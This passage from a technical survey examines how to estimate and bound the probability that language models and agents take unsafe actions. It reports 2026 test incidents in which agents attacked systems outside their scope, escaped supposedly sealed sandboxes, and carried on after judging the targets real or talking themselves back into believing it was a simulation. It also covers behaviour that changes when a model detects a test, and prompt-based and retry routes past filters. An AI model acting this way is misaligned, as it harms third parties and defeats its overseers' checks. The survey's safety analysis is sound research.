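For Olmo-3-7B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from one to 56. A harmful answer shows that $u(s)$ is above zero for that request, but if only one in 10,000 answers is harmful, the probability could be very small. The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B had given harmful answers to more.

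With this many samples, rare grading errors matter. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. Olmo-3-7B's result limits how much of the figures these mistakes can explain. If false alarms were spread evenly over requests, they could affect at most about one in 50,000 of its answers. The grader might still be less accurate on other models' answers.

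### Estimating a rare answer from a few hundred samples

If $u(s) = 0.0001$, 500 ordinary samples contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton applied to inputs. Here the request stays fixed, and the answers come from an altered version of the model, $q$, that gives harmful answers more often. The estimate from $k$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$ is

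$$\hat u(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s)}{q(a_i \mid s)}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i \in U(s)].$$

Each harmful answer counts for less than 1 if $q$ is more likely to produce it than the original model $\pi$ is. On average, this weighting corrects exactly for the change of model.

Suppose $q$ makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, so that 10% of its answers are harmful. Of 500 samples, about 50 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is therefore about $50 \times 0.001/500 = 0.0001$, with a standard error of about 13% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need more than 500,000 answers to be as precise.

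In practice, the weights vary from answer to answer, so the savings are smaller. In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. It also helped with two faults in answers to harmless questions, flattering the user and inventing facts, and it helped most where the fault was rarest.

The estimator is correct on average only if $q$ can produce every harmful answer that $\pi$ can. Even then, if $q$ rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that is common under $\pi$, most estimates will be too low and a few will be much too high. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

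### The same request in other words

To see how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase the other four, which concerned biological hazards. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. The next table gives the estimates for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

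| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

If these estimates are right, any bound that holds for every prompt must be at least 0.19 for Phi-4 and at least 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who tested only the original wording of this request would have found Phi-4 nearly perfect.

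Choosing the highest of 25 estimates tends to select one that is too high by chance, so the researchers checked the selected estimates with ordinary sampling. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

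These results also weaken any argument that relies on $u(s)$ varying smoothly. The Wasserstein bound $R + LW$ requires a limit $L$ on how fast $u(s)$ changes with distance. If distance means difference in meaning, two near-synonyms can be very close together even though their values of $u(s)$ differ by a factor of 200,000.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a large deployment

A service that answers millions of prompts will meet worse ones than a test of 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how much worse. For each test prompt they measure the probability of a specified harmful output, written $p$ here, and convert it into a score

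$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. They then look at the ten highest scores in the test. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line at the top end:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten points and extend the line. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds is where $S(\psi) = 1/n$. Solving for $\psi$ and converting back to a probability $p_n$ gives

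$$-\ln p_n = (e^b n)^{-1/|a|}.$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by the same factor. For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. Then $-\ln p_n$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 2/3. If the same factor holds for larger numbers of prompts, the worst prompt would have a probability of about 0.002 among 10,000 prompts, 0.017 among 100,000 and 0.065 among a million.

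Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Another model wrote the prompts, which asked about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

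The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Larger tests improved accuracy, and with 900 test prompts and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a model can compute that without generating any answers. The probability of giving *some* harmful answer is higher. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

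They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be to choose a misaligned answer, such as a power-seeking one, to a multiple-choice question under the worst system prompt. A system prompt is the set of instructions a business uses to set up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice. The average error was 0.05, but it was 0.14 on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half.

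The forecast assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The forecast predicts the highest risk among $n$ prompts from one source, which can be far below the supremum over all prompts. Even paraphrasing the prompts could invalidate it.

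Angell and colleagues made the same assumption when they used their estimates to predict the worst of a set of unseen prompts. They split 7,725 paraphrases at random, 30% for the test and 70% for the deployment, and the predictions were close. But each request had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every request in the deployment also had a paraphrase in the test.

The fitted line can't reveal a uniform bound either. As $n$ grows, $-\ln p_n$ shrinks towards zero, so the predicted probability for the worst prompt approaches 1. If a model had a uniform bound of 0.01, for example, its highest scores would eventually stop following the line. But the ten points from a small test could all lie too far below 0.01 to show this change.

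### What the reported rates for agents average over

The public evidence for the most capable models consists mainly of rates from agent tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers try to provoke harm, how they score it, which threats they consider and how they sample. Three results from 2026 show how much these choices matter.

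In September, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated cybersecurity exercise. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed such an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

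AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and the simulation had no internet connection. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model proposed the attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2% is therefore an average over runs in which easier approaches had already failed. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally.

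Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs. If it was the same for each model, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and three by GPT-5.6 Sol. With 48 runs, the absence of attacks by GPT-5.5 would show with 95% confidence only that its attack rate on this exercise is below about 6%.

Two months earlier, AISI had run an exercise with live internet access and the classifiers off. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that agents acted against real targets outside the test in ten of 122 runs (8.2%) across seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, so at least eight of the ten runs were Mythos 5's. The other five models took none. If the seven models had equal shares of the 122 runs, Mythos 5 would have acted against real targets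 in about half of its runs.

The runs were not independent. One agent left messages and account details in public places, and agents in later runs found and used them. A confidence bound that treats the 122 runs as independent trials would overstate what the test established.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched a much larger set, 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs. The company found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the open internet from a supposedly sealed environment and broke into a real organisation's systems.

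| Reported rate | Runs | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra | number not given | simulation without internet; classifiers off; summary of failed attempts |
| 8.2% across seven models | 122 | live internet; classifiers off |
| 0.002% across Claude models | 141,006 | internet supposedly blocked |

The lowest rate is about 1/14,000 of the highest, but it depends heavily on how often someone had misconfigured the environment, because a model could reach outside systems only in those cases. If only 30 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, the rate in those runs would be 10%. The ratio therefore doesn't show that Claude models are 14,000 times safer. None of the three figures bounds $u(s)$, because each is an average over runs, and each run contains many states.

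### Contexts that look like tests

A language model's context often contains clues about whether the model is being tested, such as an artificial company name or a date that doesn't fit. Since these clues are part of the state, a policy can have a low $u(s)$ in states that contain them and a high $u(s)$ in other states.

Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 0.1% of contexts that contain a clue that it is being tested, and in 5% of contexts that don't. If every test context contains such a clue, the measured rate is 0.1%. If 80% of contexts in real use contain none, the rate there is about 4%. We could not have predicted this from a bound on the density ratio, because contexts without clues have probability zero in the test. The test can also overestimate the rate, if a model takes risks in a simulation that it would avoid in a real system.

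The three incidents at Anthropic involved different models, which reacted differently. Claude was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, a practice hacking task, and its instructions said it had no internet access.

- Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued the attack.
- Mythos 5 worked out that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack. It then reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation, and continued.
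- A newer research prototype concluded that the target was real and stopped, though Anthropic thought that it had still gone too far.

The prototype's behaviour changed once it judged the target to be real, while Opus 4.7's did not. These are single cases from different environments, so they can't show how often such a judgement changes what a model does. Measuring that would require a controlled comparison of the same task with and without the clues.

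It is harder to tell what the agents believed in AISI's July runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the reasoning of an agent that was trying to get malicious code into a public project. The agent judged that the year was probably 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real", yet it appears to have treated the project's developers as part of the exercise. AISI is still unsure when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. It calls awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results, and says the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

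*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises the problem. It assumes that a model's behaviour can depend on signs of being evaluated, and that some possible models behave the same way in every evaluated interaction but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, finite testing cannot tell these models apart, as with the two policies that pass the same test.

More tests of the same kind may not help. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it infers it is being tested. All the test results then depend on that strategy, so together they can't carry more information about the model's safety than the strategy does.

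### Why sampling leaves every output some probability

At each step, a language model computes a number $z_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. If the specification forbids even one answer that fits within the length limit, then $u(s) > 0$ in that state.

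This rules out a uniform bound of zero but allows extremely small ones. If the highest and lowest logits differ by 30 and the temperature is 1, each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 has a probability of at least $e^{-30}/100{,}000$, or about $10^{-18}$. A given 50-token answer then has a probability of at least about $10^{-901}$, and a service could run for the lifetime of the universe without producing an answer that unlikely.

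Some tokens do get zero probability in practice. Computers round the smallest probabilities down to zero, and many services sample only from the most likely tokens, for instance the smallest set whose total probability reaches 95%. But these methods remove tokens because they are unlikely, not because they are unsafe, so an unsafe token stays in the set when the context makes it likely.

Safety training usually lowers probabilities without removing any. The ideal result of RLHF with the standard KL penalty is

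$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\lambda}}{Z(s)},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Any finite reward leaves a possible answer possible. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call such training "support-preserving" and argue that it can never match a procedure that deletes harmful outputs.

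If half of the original model's answers to a request are unsafe, the formula implies that rewarding safe answers by $20.7\lambda$ more than unsafe ones reduces the unsafe share to one in a billion. The difficulty is achieving that difference in every context, including those that the training data did not cover.

Dutt and colleagues also added increasingly strong filters to existing models and found that the rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence for a permanent floor, because they identified harmful outputs by keywords. A refusal that repeats the dangerous term in the question could count as harmful no matter how good the filter was.

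### Behaviour expectation bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) present a stronger negative result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a behaviour such as politeness. The *behaviour expectation* of a model after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it writes.

They then treat the model as a mixture of two writers, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved. If $P(x)$ is the probability that the model would write the text $x$ from a blank start, then

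$$P(x) = \alpha P_-(x) + (1-\alpha)P_+(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of texts that come from the ill-behaved writer $P_-$. Safety training can make $\alpha$ very small, but a prompt changes the odds. After a prompt $x$, the odds that the ill-behaved writer is at work are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(x)}{P_+(x)}.$$

A prompt that is much more typical of the ill-behaved writer can therefore make it dominate, however small $\alpha$ was. The theorem has three assumptions:

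- $\alpha$ is above zero.
- After *every* prompt, the ill-behaved writer's average score is at most $\gamma$, a negative number.
- The two writers remain distinguishable. In text by the ill-behaved writer, each new sentence raises $\ln[P_-(x)/P_+(x)]$ by more than $\beta$ on average.

Under these assumptions, for any $\eta > 0$ there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma + \eta$. It needs no more than about

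$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\eta} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. With $\alpha = 10^{-9}$, $\beta = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, three sentences are enough. Reducing $\alpha$ by a further factor of a million raises the number only to four.

### Does the theorem exclude small bounds or only zero?

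Suppose the specification forbids every sentence with a negative score. Unsafe sentences then score at least −1 and safe ones at least 0, so the average score in state $s$ is at least $-u(s)$, where $u(s)$ is the probability of an unsafe sentence. If some prompt brings the average below $\gamma + \eta$, then $u(s)$ exceeds $|\gamma| - \eta$ for that prompt. Since $\eta$ can be as small as we like, the theorem rules out every uniform bound on $u$ below $|\gamma|$. With $\gamma = -0.8$, for example, no bound below 0.8 can hold.

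However, this conclusion depends on the assumption about a persistently ill-behaved writer, which is much stronger than the fact that every output has some probability. Compare two models:

| Chance that the next sentence is unsafe | Constant model | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of a text | 2 in a billion | 2 in a billion |
| After one unsafe sentence | 2 in a billion | 49% |
| After two unsafe sentences | 2 in a billion | 99% |

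The constant model has the same tiny risk of producing an unsafe sentence at every point in a text, whatever came before. In the mixture model, one text in a billion comes from a writer whose sentences are unsafe 99% of the time, and the rest come from a writer whose sentences are unsafe one time in a billion. Both models can produce any unsafe text, and they look the same at the start of a text. But the constant model's risk is at most 2 in a billion for every prompt, while no bound below 0.99 holds for every prompt given to the mixture model.

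The theorem doesn't apply to the constant model because that model can't be written as a mixture in which an ill-behaved writer has a fixed share $\alpha$. If such a writer produced only unsafe sentences, the model would write ten of them in a row with probability at least $\alpha$. The constant model does so with probability about $10^{-87}$, which keeps shrinking as the text gets longer.

The same reasoning works for any small bound. If $u(s) \le 0.001$ in every state, the chance of four unsafe sentences in a row is at most $10^{-12}$. But a writer that produces only unsafe sentences and has a share of $10^{-9}$ makes that chance at least $10^{-9}$, a contradiction. So the ill-behaved writer alone rules out low uniform bounds, even without assuming that the two writers are distinguishable. That assumption determines how short the harmful prompt can be.

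The important question is therefore whether trained models resemble the mixture model. Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model, on agreeableness and on hostility to immigration. They could not extract a real ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model as a substitute and prompted the original with the copy's text. In the agreeableness test, the original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to what their formula predicted. A standard system prompt asking for good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence.

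This is evidence that bad text in the context made more bad text likely, as in the mixture model. But it covers one family of small models and two mild behaviours, and an experiment with a few prompts can't show that the ill-behaved component persists after *every* prompt. For example, a model might reply unpleasantly in an unpleasant conversation but still refuse to help with a weapon.

In the first version of their paper, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) wrote that any behaviour with a positive probability has a prompt that triggers it. The constant model is a counterexample. The later version qualifies this claim with the words "within the limits of this framework". It also requires the two writers to remain distinguishable only on average over text by the ill-behaved writer, rather than after every prompt.

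Wolf and colleagues answer several objections in an appendix to the later version. They argue that the mixture is realistic because a model learns from many sources of text, so one can always write its distribution as a sum over sources and sort them into better and worse behaved. This shows that some mixture exists, but not that the worse part stays bad after every prompt. Fine-tuning further weakens the argument, since the model's outputs no longer simply reflect the texts it first learned from. They cite the success of their stand-in as evidence that an attacker could find such a prompt without access to the ill-behaved component. They concede that the theorem covers only the next sentence and not a long answer, although one could apply it to paragraphs instead.

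Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about five times as large for the chat model as for the same model before safety training. So they conjecture that RLHF might make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger, because the bad component becomes easier to tell apart from the rest.

Their other theorems cover common safeguards, some under extra assumptions. If the system prompt includes instructions to behave well, the length at which a harmful prompt is guaranteed to exist grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the user needs more text because the model's polite replies count as evidence for the well-behaved writer. If a service samples 1,000 answers and returns the best one, the required length increases by $\ln(1000)/\beta$, which is less than one sentence for $\beta = 10$.

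Limiting the user's text to a few sentences could protect a model if $\alpha$ were small enough. Suppose no sentence can change $\ln[P_-(x)/P_+(x)]$ by more than 30. Three sentences can then multiply the odds by at most $e^{90}$, so $\alpha$ would have to be about $10^{-45}$ to keep the ill-behaved writer's share below one in a million. Agents that read folders and web pages take in thousands of sentences, and the required $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially with the number of sentences.

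All these theorems concern what the model writes. If a separate program checks each command and blocks every forbidden one, the combined policy of model and checker has zero probability of executing a forbidden command, even when the model is almost certain to propose one.

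## How can a policy be built so that a bound holds in every state?

Developers can get a bound that holds in every state by blocking forbidden commands, proving a property of the network itself, keeping a new policy close to one they trust, or accepting only outputs that come with a proof. Each method shifts the difficulty to another component, which must be correct in every state for the bound to hold in every state.

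### Filters

An *action mask* removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. It sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the others:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{1-u(s)} \quad \text{for } a \notin U(s).$$

When a user has edited a database, the file agent's safe commands have a total probability of 0.2, so the mask makes each of them five times as likely. A *shield* lets the policy choose an action, then replaces it with a permitted one if it is forbidden. A shield suits a language model that writes commands token by token, because a half-written command could still turn out safe or unsafe. With either filter, $u(s) = 0$ in every state, as long as the filter recognises every forbidden action and at least one permitted action remains.

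Recognising every forbidden action is hard. A filter that blocks `rm` doesn't stop an agent from deleting files with `find -delete` or a short Python script. The developer can instead make a folder read-only, so that the operating system blocks any attempt to change it. Another option is to permit only commands that the filter can show to be safe. The filter's mistakes then block harmless commands instead of allowing harmful ones, but they add up over a run. If the filter blocks 5% of harmless commands, independently, about 99% of runs with 100 harmless commands will have at least one blocked.

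Some filters also block actions that would lead to harm later, for example by keeping the system inside an invariant set. These methods need a model of the environment to predict future safety (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025, *SPoRt*).

Developers who have no exact rule for $U(s)$ often train a second model to recognise unsafe actions. Suppose such a filter catches 99% of the unsafe commands that the file agent proposes in its quiet folder. About 76% of these commands come from states with database edits. The filter could reach 99% by missing every unsafe command that involves one database format, which appears in 1.3% of the states with database edits, and catching all the others. In the quiet folder, the agent would then carry out only one unsafe command in about 480,000 steps. But it would still act unsafely with probability 0.8 in states with that format, so the filter would not improve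 the agent's best uniform bound. On a team where such states make up 10% of all states, the agent's unsafe-action rate would be 8%.

To get a uniform bound, the developer has to limit the miss rate in every state. Let $m(s)$ be the probability that the filter misses an unsafe action that the policy proposes in state $s$. If the system replaces every blocked action with a safe one, the probability of carrying out an unsafe action is $m(s)\,u(s)$. A miss rate of at most 1% in every state would therefore give the file agent a uniform bound of 0.008. Adding a second filter that also catches 99% would raise the average catch rate to 99.99% only if the two filters' misses were independent. Independence is as hard to confirm here as it was for flight-control programs.

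The bound also depends on what happens after a block. Many systems would ask the model to try again until a command passes. If the filter passes all safe commands, the probability that the command finally carried out is unsafe is

$$\frac{m(s)\,u(s)}{m(s)\,u(s) + 1 - u(s)}.$$

The table gives this probability for a filter that misses 1% of unsafe commands in every state.

| Unsafe probability before filtering | Replace a blocked command | Retry until a command passes |
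|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

When a prompt makes the model almost certain to propose something unsafe, retrying after each rejection gives the model hundreds of chances to get past the filter. A filter that misses 1% of unsafe proposals in every state therefore gives no useful uniform bound unless the developer also limits the number of retries.

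### Proofs about a network

A developer could also try to prove that a policy or filter behaves correctly on every input in some region. One method, *bound propagation*, passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once, whereas testing inputs one at a time leaves those in between unchecked.

Suppose there is an obstacle ahead of a robot, at a sideways distance $x$ from the centre of its path, between −1 metre (left) and 1 metre (right). A network with two hidden neurons computes how strongly the robot prefers braking to accelerating, as a difference $z$ between two logits:

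$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad z = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

The robot should prefer braking, so $z$ has to be positive for every $x$ from −1 to 1. The simplest kind of bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so this method can only show that $z$ is at least $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$, which doesn't prove that $z$ is positive. In fact, $z$ equals $1.5 - |x|$, which never falls below 0.5. The bound is too low because the method ignores that $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both be large at the same time.

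One remedy is to split the range of $x$. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $h_2 = 0$, and when $x$ is between −1 and 0, $h_1 = 0$. In both cases $z$ is at least 0.5, which proves the property. In a larger network, each neuron whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce about $10^{15}$ cases.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a constant. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $h_1$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $h_2$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. When these lines are added, $x$ cancels:

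$$h_1 + h_2 \le \frac{1+x}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1.$$

So $z$ is at least 0.5, and we can prove this without any splitting. The lines rarely fit this well in larger networks, but a verifier can combine them with splitting.

The safety guarantee from this proof depends on how the robot chooses its actions. If it always takes the likelier action, then $u(s) = 0$ throughout the region. If it samples at temperature 1, the probability of accelerating is $1/(1+e^{z})$, which can be as high as 0.38 when $z = 0.5$. A bound of 0.001 would require $z$ to be at least 6.9. The proof also does not cover obstacles outside the region or a faulty camera that gives the wrong $x$.

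Proofs can cover an unlimited number of inputs when the component is simple enough. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) studies small learned blocks on three language models. A block answers yes-or-no questions about two people in a family by chaining statements together over several loops of computation. For all 23 training runs that learned the task, the paper proves two properties that hold however long the context is:

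- The block never answers yes when the correct answer is no.
- It answers every question about two different people correctly within the number of loops it is given, provided that the family relations contain no cycle.

For nine of these runs, Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has also confirmed the proof.

The checks also rejected all five training runs that did not learn the task, including one that testing could easily have missed. The block from that run was right on all 3,000 random contexts when it ran until it settled. But it took two loops per statement, so it was wrong on chains of four or more statements at the number of loops where the system reads its answer.

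These proofs take the block's input bits as given, so how well the language model turns text into those bits has to be measured. If the model misread 0.1% of test contexts, the proof would limit the overall error rate on similar contexts to 0.1%, but the model could still misread every context of some other kind.

Proving properties of an entire large model is much harder. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) discusses an approach that uses access to a model's internals and tools for interpreting them. According to the paper, this approach gives stronger guarantees than the paper's own method, which can only query the model, but did not yet scale to the same problems and models.

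### Limits on the ratio to a trusted policy

Sometimes a developer already trusts a *reference policy* $\pi_0$ and wants a more useful policy $\pi$ that stays close to it. A ratio limit requires

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le \alpha\,\pi_0(a \mid s)$$

for every action in every state. Adding up both sides over the forbidden actions gives $u(s) \le \alpha\,u_0(s)$, where $u_0(s)$ is the reference policy's unsafe probability. If the reference policy has a uniform bound $\varepsilon$, the new policy therefore has a uniform bound $\alpha\varepsilon$. And if the reference policy never takes unsafe actions because a mask removes them, the new policy never takes them either.

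Usually, however, the developer knows only how often the reference policy's *runs* go wrong. Cloete and colleagues derive a bound for this case. A run's probability is a product in which a change of policy affects only the action probabilities, and each of these rises by at most a factor of $\alpha$. Any particular run of $T$ steps is therefore at most $\alpha^T$ times as likely as before. Adding up over all the runs that violate the safety property gives

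$$\varepsilon_{\text{task}} = \alpha^T \varepsilon_{\text{base}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ bounds the chance of a violation under the reference policy and $\varepsilon_{\text{task}}$ bounds it under the new one. The table shows how quickly the bound grows from $\varepsilon_{\text{base}} = 0.0001$.

| Ratio limit $\alpha$ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.00027 |
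| 1.01 | 0.00011 | 0.00027 | over 1 |
| 1.05 | 0.00016 | 0.013 | over 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.00093 | over 1 | over 1 |

A policy can reach this limit. Suppose a robot falls off a ledge only if it turns left 100 times in a row, and the reference policy turns left with probability 0.912 at each step. The chance of a fall is $0.912^{100}$, or about 0.0001. If the new policy turns left 5% more often, with probability 0.958, the chance of a fall rises to about 0.013.

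A uniform bound on the reference policy prevents this growth. If $u_0(s)$ is at most 0.000001 in every state, the chance of an unsafe action in 100 steps is at most about 0.0001, the table's starting figure. With $\alpha = 1.05$, the limit rises to 0.00000105 for each state and only to 0.000105 for the run. The exponential factor appears because an average over runs does not show where the reference policy's risk lies.

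SPoRt, the method Cloete and colleagues built on their bound, first tests the reference policy to find $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$. Then, at each step, it replaces the new policy's action distribution with the closest one that satisfies the ratio limit. Cloete and colleagues assume that both policies draw actions from bell curves. The adjusted curve must be narrower than the reference policy's, because a wider one would exceed any ratio limit far enough from the centre.

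The SPoRt experiments used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the reference policy gave $\varepsilon_{\text{base}} = 0.009$ with very high confidence. To keep $\alpha^T$ small, the robot made decisions a tenth as often as usual, and each run lasted at most 21 steps. Even so, the bound reached 1 at about $\alpha = 1.25$. At $\alpha = 1.12$, the bound was 0.1, and the robot reached the goal only 2% faster, in 13.7 steps on average instead of 14.0.

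The actual risk grew far more slowly than the formula's bound. Up to $\alpha = 1.25$, direct tests of 1,000 runs put an upper bound of about 0.025 on the chance of a violation. For a policy that SPoRt had trained under the ratio limit, the tested bound was still about 0.025 at $\alpha = 100$, where the policy needed 12.0 steps on average. But a policy trained without regard to the hazard violated the property much more often at $\alpha = 100$. The formula gives both policies the same bound, so a developer who wants to use a large ratio limit has to rely on new tests, which have the usual limits of testing.

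The bound also depends on the distribution on which the developer measured the reference policy. Cloete and colleagues require the starting states and the environment's transitions to stay the same. If they change, the product must also include the ratio of each new probability to the old one. For the file agent, moving to the busy folder makes the step from a routine state to a rare one 111 times as likely. Multiplying 0.0001 by 111 twice gives more than 1, so the bound is useless for runs of two or more steps.

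Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the ratio limit from data instead of from a worst-case product. They cap the new policy's probability for each action at $\beta$ times the reference policy's, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\min\big(\pi(a \mid s),\, \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid s)\big)}{\psi(s)},$$

where $\psi(s)$ is the total before rescaling. The final ratio can therefore be as high as $\beta/\psi(s)$. For example, suppose the reference policy acts unsafely with probability 0.01 and the new one with probability 0.5. With $\beta = 2$, the cap lowers the new policy's unsafe probability to 0.02 and leaves its safe probability at 0.5. Rescaling these to a total of one raises the unsafe probability to 0.038, nearly four times the reference policy's.

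To choose $\beta$, their method estimates the capped policy's risk by reweighting the outcomes of earlier actions, starting with actions from the reference policy. It begins with a small $\beta$, where the capped policy equals the reference policy, and raises it until the estimate would exceed the user's limit. This gives a guarantee on the expected loss, with an extra term that depends on how much the chosen $\beta$ would change if one data point were replaced. The theorem uses exact weights, which require too much computation, so in practice the method uses approximations.

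In a test on designing sequences that resemble biological molecules, the share of unusable proposals quickly rose above 80% without this control. The method kept the share under control, and for some limits above 60% it also found better sequences because it wasted fewer attempts. But Prinster and colleagues stress that the guarantee is an average over contexts and calibration data and depends on a stable distribution of contexts. As with a limit on average cost, a policy could therefore meet the guarantee and still be unsafe in every context of a rare kind.

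### Outputs that come with a proof

A developer who can't guarantee that a model is right can still refuse to use its answer until the model proves it. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. To prove this, it supplies the numbers −1 and 3, and a simple program checks that

$$84 \times (-1) + 30 \times 3 = 6$$

and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A model that claimed 3 could not supply suitable numbers, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. The program would also reject 12, which does not divide 30. It never accepts a wrong answer, whichever model produced it.

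Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, generalise this idea with *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier questions a prover over several rounds and then accepts or rejects its claim. The verifier has two properties:

- *Completeness*: some honest prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer to every input.
- *Soundness*: for every input and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most $\sigma$, whatever the prover does.

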